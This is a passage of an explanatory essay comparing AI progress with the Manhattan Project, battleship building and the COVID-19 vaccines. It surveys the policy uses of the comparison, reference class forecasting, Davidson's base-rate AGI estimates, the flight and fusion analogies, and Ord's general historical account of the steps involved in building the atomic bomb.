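# The Manhattan Project, the Trinity Test and Battleship Building as Comparisons for AI Progress

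## The historical projects and how AI came to be compared with them

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Officials, analysts and AI researchers now often compare it with the development of artificial intelligence (AI), especially the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Some of them want the United States to repeat the project, and some, often the same people, use it to forecast how much money and labour AI will attract, how quickly it will advance, or whether AGI is possible at all. The battleships that navies built in the first half of the twentieth century and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 help to check such forecasts, because each differs from the bomb in an important way.

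### The bomb, the battleships and the vaccines

Just before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists soon realized that an unchecked chain reaction would cause an enormous explosion. Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt funded a little research. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, nobody knew at that point whether a bomb was possible or whether one could be finished before the war ended.

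The United States fully committed to building a bomb in 1942. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August, according to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, another Energy Department history, and put Leslie Groves in command on 17 September, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves ran the project as a huge, urgent construction effort that employed 130,000 people at its peak. He funded two routes to a bomb at once, one through uranium and one through plutonium, because nobody could tell which would work. On 16 July 1945, his scientists set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. It exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and three days after that a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

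Battleships were the largest and most heavily armed warships of their time. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than older battleships and carried ten 12-inch guns where they had four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Other navies that could afford such ships began to build them, and Britain and Germany raced each other until the First World War. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 then halted most construction for more than a decade. The ships built after it resumed were far bigger. Japan's Yamato, which entered service in December 1941, displaced more than three times as much as Dreadnought. By then aircraft could sink a battleship from well beyond the range of its guns, and the programmes wound down during the 1940s. Over those forty years shipyards built one improved class after another, and the serious doubts were about the size, speed, armour and price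 of the next ship rather than whether it could be built.

The vaccine effort was much shorter. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna injected its first volunteers in March. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the trials would succeed, so that the factories did not have to wait for the results. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech reported in November that their vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases, and Britain's regulator authorised it on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence came out. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, the usual example of an earlier record, took about four years. But the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines both relied on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions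 for making a protein, and researchers had by then worked on its medical use for some thirty years. How fast the vaccines were depends a good deal on whether one counts those years. (The same trouble arises with the bomb, as will appear.)

### Who compares AI with the bomb, and what they want from it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the AI company OpenAI, made the comparison at length in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expected the US government to be running an AGI project in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He thought the arrangement was more likely to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than nationalisation. He presented this mainly as a prediction,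 though he plainly thought it would be worse to leave private companies in sole charge of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).

Aschenbrenner supported the forecast with two precedents. One was the spring of 2020, when American officials played down COVID-19 until, within a few weeks, the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of annual GDP. The other was Szilard, who saw early that a bomb might be possible and was mocked when he asked his colleagues for secrecy. Scientists changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the government followed. Aschenbrenner expected opinion about AGI to shift in the same way. Both precedents concern how suddenly a frightened government can act, but only Szilard's bears on whether engineers can build the technology.

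The proposal reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put it first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The report, which all twelve commissioners voted for, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI suppliers a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides which orders American suppliers must fill first. The recommendation includes no date or sum of money.

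Chris Wright, who became US energy secretary in February 2025, took up the phrase almost at once. His department descends from the Manhattan Project and runs the laboratories that grew out of it. Outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he told journalists that the original project had come together in two and a half years and that AI was the next one (Laskey, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*). Later that week, at an event with OpenAI, he announced "the start of a new Manhattan Project" and went straight on to the need for more energy (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). He repeated the comparison in April, when his department offered 16 federal sites to data-centre builders, aiming to have the data centres running by the end of 2027 (U.S. Department of Energy,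 *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). On each occasion Wright was promoting something practical, such as faster work at the laboratories, more power or more land for data centres, rather than offering a worked-out forecast.

The comparison entered an official order on 24 November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the energy secretary to build a platform that joins the government's supercomputers and scientific data to AI models, list at least 20 scientific challenges, and show a first working version on one of them within 270 days. It never uses the term AGI. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade,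 according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). By July 2026 the department had picked 278 projects, Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The mission is a broad programme of research grants and shared computing, so it is a poor match for the Manhattan Project. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington policy institute IFP, contrasts the Manhattan Project's single goal with the Genesis Mission's 26.

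People who call for an "AI Manhattan Project" can mean quite different things. Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, want the Army to help build and guard data centres and power plants. They argue that today's race relies on mathematics and model designs that everyone already knows, so chips, data and scale matter more than secluded scientists. Berg and Ho (2025), in the research group Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, took the phrase to mean that the US government starts the project, private computing resources are pooled, and yearly investment in computing reaches about the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme took at its peak. On those assumptions, they estimated that the largest AI training runs could arrive about two years ahead of the existing trend.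 They said they were neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

Some people compare AI with nuclear history out of concern for danger and control, not to argue for more speed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric and press coverage, including among people who hope to borrow from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or set up an international inspectorate for AI. She thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, a September 2026 article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, compares a petition from July 1945 with a document from July 2026. Szilard and 69 other project scientists signed the petition, which opposed bombing cities without warning. In the 2026 document, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the government to build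 the technical means of slowing automated AI development. These comparisons draw on what happened after scientists knew that a bomb was possible, so they offer little help in predicting when AGI might arrive.

### Three claims inside one comparison

The comparison with the bomb supports three separate claims about pace and feasibility. A speaker can move from one to another without noticing, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

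The claim about size is that AI will receive an effort as large as the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner's trillions and the Commission's request for funds are both versions of this claim. Measured by spending alone, it has already come true, though not in the way either described. La Nación calculates that the big American cloud and AI companies spend the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted cost out of their own budgets about every 19 days. The government half of the forecast has not happened. Competing private companies still build the leading systems, and the Genesis Mission does not change that. Total spending also doesn't show whether a single pooled project would get more out of the same money.

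The claim about speed is that AI will advance as fast as the bomb did. Wright's figure of two and a half years is typical, but it depends heavily on which event is taken as the start. Trinity came two years and ten months after Groves's appointment and a little over six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale American effort to December 1941, about three years and seven months before the test. All of these figures are accurate, yet the longest is more than twice the shortest. Anyone who applies one of them to AI has to say which event in AI's history corresponds to the chosen start, and there is no agreed candidate. It could be the first large neural networks, the first chatbots that the public used, or some future government decision. The choice can move the forecast by more than a decade.

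The feasibility claim is that people can achieve AI's goal. Aschenbrenner supports it with Szilard's story, arguing that because respectable scientists doubted the bomb and it worked, doubts about AGI should not count for much. The parallel is weakest over what "worked" means. Nobody could dispute Trinity's result, because the device would either explode or not. AGI has no such test, which matters because the Commission's definition contains two very different standards. It begins with systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled an ordinary professional at nearly everything but lost to the best specialists at many things would satisfy half of the definition.

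Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project and fail, or the goal could be within reach but take thirty years. Berg and Ho's estimate, for example, is a careful claim about size and speed but not feasibility. It covers how much computing a project could buy and by when, but not what the resulting model could do.

### What AI can do in late 2026

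AI has advanced a great deal since the forecasts of 2024 and 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that plan and carry out jobs of many steps by themselves, sometimes in large teams. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. The results in mathematics support the first forecast, and the second is coming true early at the AI companies. AI is also speeding up research, which could become self-reinforcing. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

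Whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed his audience to the era of AGI when he presented the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, according to La Nación. His claim is defensible on a loose reading of "most cognitive work". No existing system meets the standard that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission set two years earlier, because none beats the best people at every task, and the models still fail at a fair amount of work that a competent professional could finish in an afternoon.

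## How a past project becomes a forecast

When Chris Wright said that the Manhattan Project came together in two and a half years, he was inviting his listeners to expect something similar on the basis of one past case. People usually forecast from history in one of two ways, which go wrong for different reasons.

Some forecasters collect past cases that they judge similar enough to the new one, called a reference class, and measure how often or how fast those cases reached the outcome in question. The result is a base rate. Others argue by analogy. They pick out a feature that a single past case shares with the new one and infer a similar outcome. Aschenbrenner's use of Szilard is an analogy, and the shared feature is that experts doubted both technologies.

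A base rate misleads if its cases aren't comparable or if it leaves out the failures. An analogy misleads if the shared feature had little to do with the outcome. Wright's figure comes from only one case, so it isn't really a base rate, even though it is a number of years.

### From a school curriculum to the Edinburgh tram

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the case for base rates in the 1970s. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a story about his own misjudgement, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and the members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He realised that about 40 per cent had given up, and he could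 not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought his own team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

The expert had made two forecasts of the same project. His guess on the slip of paper took the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, such as its plan, its people and its likely obstacles. His answer about the other teams took the outside view, which ignores those details and uses the results of similar projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts in general. They argued that people treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

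Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned this into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable. The forecaster then finds the spread of outcomes in that class and places the new project within it. Flyvbjerg distrusted the usual estimates because rail projects in his data had cost 45 per cent more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more, with no improvement over seventy years. Honest technical errors would have scattered around zero and shrunk as methods improved, so he concluded that planners were either fooling themselves or misleading the people who paid.

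The first practical use of this method was in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters of a tram line put its basic cost at £255 million and added 25 per cent for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup set aside that allowance and looked at the record of other rail projects. Based on that record, the promoters needed to add 40 per cent to the basic cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. That meant a budget of £357 million or £400 million. Judged by the other projects alone, the promoters' budget was therefore more likely to be exceeded than met.

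In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) tested the method. Their reference class implied adding 13 per cent to an early cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 44 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. For each of 18 road projects, they calculated the additions from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered its cost. The smaller addition was enough in 9 of the 18 cases and the larger in 14, or 78 per cent.

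That is weaker support than it looks. If each of 18 different numbers is compared with the median of the other 17, the nine lowest will always fall below it and the nine highest above. The result would therefore have been 9 out of 18 whatever the roads had cost, and much the same is true of the 14. A harder test would apply the additions from old projects to later ones.

Reference class forecasting suits roads and railways, which governments build over and over. Flyvbjerg noted that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Both limits could apply to AGI, an unfamiliar technology whose promoters expect an unprecedented outcome.

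### Which class?

Flyvbjerg and co-authors concede in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that choosing the reference class "involves both art and science". A new road in Hong Kong, for example, belongs to two classes that give different forecasts. For an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, the Hong Kong class implies adding 44 per cent to the estimate, while the 172 roads that Flyvbjerg used for the British government imply adding 32 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the Hong Kong figure applies to estimates from an earlier stage of planning, which is itself another way to sort roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also dropped projects that had started before 1993, when the department changed how it estimated risk. That was sensible, but a different choice would have produced different numbers.

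Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect both frequentism and its rivals. Frequentism defines a probability as the rate at which something happens within a class, and people often think the problem refutes it. The rivals include subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape the problem by calling a figure for AGI a personal degree of belief, because something has to guide that belief, and a different choice of comparison would have led to a different figure.

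According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, someone who predicts a great many cases together can use statistical tools to keep the reference class problem small, though those tools cannot solve it for any individual case. They can therefore help an insurer, but not someone forecasting the arrival of AGI, who has only one case to predict.

AGI fits many reference classes. When Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a careful base-rate forecast of AGI, his reviewers proposed several that he had not used. One was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Another was the delay between a technology's conception and its realisation, as from Charles Babbage's plans for a computer to Alan Turing, or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright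 brothers. A third was hard business problems. Even the first class would need some sorting, because it includes both flying to the moon, which people have done, and immortality, which nobody has achieved.

### Davidson's calculation

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked when someone should expect AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into it and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, which is close to the stricter of the two standards in the US-China Commission's definition. This person knows nothing about neural networks or chatbots and can reason only from history.

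He began with the French mathematician Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer, (N + 1)/(N + 2), works as though you had made two extra observations before the first day, one sunrise and one failure to rise. Applying the same rule to AGI, which had not arrived in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, gives a 1 in 66 chance that it arrives in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance that it arrives in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036.

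Davidson thought this far too generous. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the recluse in 1956 gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent, which is absurd, since nothing about the world has changed. Davidson therefore kept the updating rule but changed the starting assumption.

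Call the chance of success in the very first year *p*. Before any work begins, imagine 1/*p* tries, exactly one of which succeeded. If *p* is 1/300, that means 300 imaginary tries and one success, a success rate of 1 in 300, as it should be. Now add *n* real years, all of them failures. There have been 1/*p* + *n* tries and still only one success, so the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

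The imaginary tries are a shortcut for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence shifts belief among the possibilities. Suppose that AGI has some fixed but unknown chance *x* of arriving in any year of effort. Spread your belief over the possible values of *x* in proportion to (1 − *x*) raised to the power 1/*p* − 2, and the average value of *x* is *p*. A failed year is more likely if *x* is small, and it multiplies the weight on each value by (1 − *x*). That adds one to the power, exactly as if 1/*p* had been larger by one. After *n* failures the average is 1/(1/*p* + *n*), the same answer as before. (The recipe assumes one imaginary success. Davidson also tried other numbers, which make belief move faster or slower.)

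To cover several years, multiply the chances of failing in each. The chance of failing next year is (1/*p* + *n* − 1)/(1/*p* + *n*). If that year does fail, *n* goes up by one, and the top of the next fraction equals the bottom of the last. Everything in between cancels. Over *m* years the chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{m}{1/p + n + m - 1}$$

After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 is 16/(1/*p* + 79). A first-year chance *p* of 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9 per cent. For 1/300 it is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, and for 1/1000 it is 16/1079, or 1.5 per cent. These results match Davidson's published figures, as do the results for the other values of *p* he lists.

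Under the formula, decades of failure lower the estimate only slightly. Someone who in 1956 put the annual chance of AGI at 1 in 300 would put it at 1 in 364 by the end of 2020, a drop of less than a fifth after 64 years. Someone who started at 1 in 1000 would barely change their estimate. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by that year much below 5 per cent must do so mainly because they believed, before research began, that building it would probably take centuries.

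### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson took *p* from reference classes. He gave most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is explicitly trying to build. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists examples of what research has achieved. The steam engine took from 1712 to 1860 to supply 80 per cent of American power. Treatments for infection went from folklore in 1900 to most of today's classes of antibiotic by 1962. The list also includes the atomic bomb as one of the quickest examples. Nobody knew of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and the bomb had been built by 1945.

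The mean time was 78 years. In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of 1 in N gives about a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years, so times like these suggest a *p* between 1/100 and 1/50. He took 1/50 as his optimistic estimate. His conservative estimate was 1/300, partly because AGI may be unusually ambitious, or may take the form of thousands of specialised systems that would each need to be built. He also divided by three because his list included only successes, and the recluse of 1956 could not have known whether AI would succeed.

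That factor of three is a guess, as he acknowledged. He called all his arguments for *p* fairly weak and thought that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. He also used three other classes. The table gives the first-year chance he drew from each and the forecast that follows from the formula.

| Reference class | First-year chance (*p*) | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
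|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/50 (optimistic); 1/300 (conservative); above 1/3000 at the least | 12%; 4.2%; above 0.5% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100; on a stricter view, below 1/300 | below 8.9%; below 4.2% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
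| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6.4% |

The reasoning behind each class is different. If researchers were pursuing ten world-changing technologies in 2020, and it would be surprising for even one to arrive within a decade, then none of them can have a very high chance of success in a given year. Perhaps two technological changes in history have been as sweeping as AGI would be, so such changes must be rare. The figure for conjectures comes from records of how long mathematicians took to settle them. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant to AGI.

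*p* matters more than nearly everything else in the calculation. Moving it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six. With *p* at 1/300, assuming half an imaginary success instead of one lowers the forecast only from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent, and counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises it only to 4.8. (Davidson considered 2000 because, on one estimate, that was roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has.) The choice of class decides *p*, and a person makes that choice by judgement, which the formula can make more consistent but can't replace.

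A forecaster can apply the same arithmetic with the bomb as the only model. On the supplement's dates the bomb took 15 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance, *p*, of about 1/16. If AI's clock started in 1956, that gives a 17 per cent chance of AGI in 2021–2036, not much above the optimistic estimate, and even the highest possible *p* would not push the result past 20 per cent. Sixty-four years without AGI already show that AI has not moved at the bomb's pace, so anyone who expects a quick, bomb-like project has to argue that the real effort began later. Starting in 2000 gives 31 per cent. The choice of start date, which is awkward to settle, enters the formula through *n*, the number of years without AGI.

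Calendar years treat 1975 and 2019 as equal amounts of effort, although far more people and machines were working on AI in 2019. When Davidson counted growth in the total work of AI researchers instead, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 per cent. When he counted growth in the compute used for the largest systems, it rose to 15. He combined these estimates, allowed a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and settled on about 8 per cent, with anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. AI's progress since 2021 makes even the top of that range look too low.

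He acknowledged that the method ignores how close today's systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving, which some people would consider the most important evidence. It also assumes that each try has the same chance of success as the last, although he found that versions with several steps to complete in order gave similar results after a few decades. He treated the outside view as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. Used that way, it is useful mainly because it forces people to say how hard they thought the problem was before they knew how things would go.

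### What held back flight, and what held back fusion

Forecasters can also ask what stopped an earlier technology from working at first, and whether something similar is stopping the new one. This is still analogy, but it demands more than Aschenbrenner's because it needs a mechanism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI and conflict, tried it in 2021 with powered flight.

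Kokotajlo imagined an argument around 1900 between an optimist and a sceptic. The optimist says that engines are the obstacle, and that once one delivers as much power for its weight as a bird's muscles do, somebody will build a flying machine within a few years. The sceptic replies that birds do many things nobody understands, such as soaring for long distances without flapping and steering without crashing, and that evolution needed an enormous number of generations to produce them. Although the sceptic sounds wiser, the figures on engines that Kokotajlo had an assistant collect fit the optimist's view. Engines' power for their weight had been rising for a long time, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the moment when it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw the data. On his reading, powered flight came in that decade because engines had become good enough,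 and the Wright brothers' ingenuity explains why they were the first to achieve it.

The parallel optimist about AI thinks the variables that matter are the size of neural networks and the length of their training, so the milestone to watch is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo was mainly rebutting the common argument that AGI must be far off because the brain is complicated, mysterious and efficient. He answered that evolution would have made the brain that way even if a cruder and larger design could do the same work, just as birds are intricate although aeroplanes are comparatively simple. A good objection has to name an ability of the brain, show that AGI needs it, and show that engineers will not work it out soon after the machines are big enough. In the 1890s, energy efficiency and control in the air would both have seemed to be such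 obstacles to powered flight. But aeroplanes flew well enough while wasting energy, and inventors solved control quickly once they had engines to practise with.

How near the milestone seemed depended on whether it was measured by total calculation or by size. A median estimate that Davidson cites puts the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or roughly 10<sup>24</sup> over thirty years. On Davidson's figures, training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about a third of that total, so the milestone was very near by that measure, even though the largest networks of the time were only about a thousandth as big as a brain. GPT-3's total was so high for its size because it was trained on far more text than any person could read. Forecasters using the same analogy would therefore have expected AGI in quite different years, depending on which measure they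 followed.

Kokotajlo's readers soon offered fusion, the process that powers the Sun, as a counterexample. In 1958 the British physicist Sir John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled fusion in a machine named Zeta, and predicted commercial power in two decades. He had to withdraw the claim within months, and the two decades passed without a fusion power station. Somebody could have named temperature and pressure as the key variables here too, and promised that the details would follow. Physicists had matched the Sun on both, but they still could not hold the hot gas steady long enough to get useful power from it.

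At first Kokotajlo accepted that control had been the obstacle to fusion, and looked for a reason why AI should resemble flight instead. He suggested that a stronger engine makes an aeroplane easier to control, and more compute makes AI easier to build because a larger network can make up for a clumsy design, whereas a hotter gas is no easier to confine. One critic replied that he had conceded too much. The Sun produces very little power for its weight, so a reactor has to do far better than match it. Progress has depended mostly on temperature, pressure and magnet strength, with instability a real but lesser difficulty. If so, fusion is late because these variables have not yet reached the high threshold it requires, and the argument from flight still holds. Kokotajlo agreed, adding that he was deferring to someone who knew more about fusion.

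This defense is slightly uncomfortable, because if the threshold for fusion was so easy to misplace, the threshold for AI may be too. The human brain shows that intelligence is possible, much as the Sun shows that fusion is possible, but neither necessarily sets the threshold that engineers have to reach. The critic also had a better counterexample. Chemists would like to build microscopic robots that copy themselves, as cells do, but however much manufacturing power they had, even a machine that could place every atom exactly, they would still need to know which arrangement of atoms to make.

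The dispute about AI is over whether compute can substitute for understanding, as engine power did for aeroplane builders. Kokotajlo thought it could, partly because AI designs run on the same computers that test them, so extra compute allows more trial and error. His critic replied that testing a billion designs leaves only a billionth of the compute for each, and that such small trials reveal little about what a brain-sized network would do. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and wanted someone to collect other attempts to build what nature had already built. That would have turned his analogy into a reference class, with the usual difficulty of deciding which cases to include.

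## What made the atomic bomb hard to build

Building the atomic bomb meant solving many separate problems, whereas Kokotajlo traced the start of powered flight to a single variable, engine power. The builders could avoid only some of these problems by taking another route, and a country that solved most of them could still fail to build a bomb. Ord (2022), then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed and graded the problems in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He offered the bomb's history as a source of hints for people thinking about technologies such as AI, but warned that the next case will differ. His study shows in detail what makes up engineering difficulty, which is the insight, labour, money and time needed to build something, given what people know at the start.

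### Necessary steps and alternative steps

Ord diagrammed the requirements for an atomic bomb as nested boxes. A country needed every box in a vertical stack but only one from a side-by-side row. At the top level, it needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment and the development of the weapon itself. The weapon could be either a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb, and the diagram breaks each of those down further.

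Each step is graded easy, medium, hard or extreme. Almost every major power could complete an easy step in less than a year, but some failed at a medium step or took years over it. A hard step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. An extreme step took many years of scientific inquiry worldwide or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. The grades are judgements based on how long each step took, how many countries failed at it and the details of the case.

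Fission fits the first description of "extreme". Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team bombarded it with neutrons, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but hardly anyone took notice, and Hahn didn't establish that it was until 1938.

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934, and apparently nobody else did before 1939. After the news of fission came out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and J. Robert Oppenheimer each worked it out within about a week. The idea was easy once people knew about fission, so a step's grade depends on what the people attempting it already know. Grades assigned afterward can't show how hard each step would have looked beforehand.

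Ord pointed out that the diagram does not show the order in which people took the steps. All five powers, for instance, started work on reactors before they realised that a reactor could make material for a bomb. He also noted that the diagram leaves out how work on one step helped with another.

### The uranium route

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A uranium bomb needs metal that is mostly uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in mass of little more than one per cent.

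The Americans tried four methods of separating uranium isotopes. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. An electromagnetic separator fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Gaseous diffusion pumps the gas through a long series of porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Thermal diffusion uses the tendency of lighter molecules to gather near a hot surface. The principles were understood, but each stage achieves very little, so making enough uranium-235 for a bomb required factories so large that many scientists doubted the idea was practical. Isotope separation took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants each took roughly a quarter of the whole budget.

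The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had trouble with centrifuges and gave them up. After the war, small teams got them to work with fairly minor changes that used existing techniques, and the centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord suspects that the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. Thermal diffusion could not produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. Late in the war, the Americans realised that each method worked best over a different range of purity, so they fed the output of one plant into the next, which proved more useful than treating the methods as alternatives.

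The physicists also had to realize that the bomb needed fast neutrons, even though slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A chain reaction that depends on slow neutrons takes so long that the heat drives the uranium apart after only a little of it has split, and the bomb fizzles. Once they understood this, the weapon itself was comparatively simple. It fires one piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another, each too small to explode alone.

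### The plutonium route

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor makes it out of the otherwise useless uranium-238. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns, within days, into plutonium-239, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can separate the two, so the plutonium route avoided the huge cost of isotope separation. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

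But this approach required building the first reactor. Its uranium had to sit inside a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so effectively that a reaction can keep going in natural uranium. It does so only if the reproduction factor, roughly the number of new fissions that each fission causes, reaches 1. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counted about 90 "piles", as people then called reactors and their test versions, built in six countries between 1939 and 1946, about 60 of them American.

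In the spring of 1942, one of Fermi's test piles at Columbia University reached a neutron reproduction factor of 0.87. The next reached 0.918, after his group removed the iron cans that had held the uranium and baked out the moisture. Purer uranium oxide raised the factor just past 1 that summer, and better graphite raised it to about 1.04 by November. On 2 December 1942, the full-sized pile in Chicago, with some 40,000 graphite bricks in 57 layers, produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

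The reactors that followed were enormous and so radioactive that the Americans had to extract the plutonium in a remote-controlled plant, where workers watched on early closed-circuit television.

The last and worst difficulty was that plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove. It sets off the chain reaction too soon if the pieces of plutonium come together only as fast as a gun can fire them. The alternative was implosion, in which explosive charges around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once. The charges had to focus the blast like lenses, and a device at the centre had to start the reaction. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed this in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The Americans were also lucky that they were already considering implosion when they learned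 of the problem. Ord adds that if they had foreseen it at the start, they might have given up on plutonium, even though it worked.

### Five countries attempt the same problem

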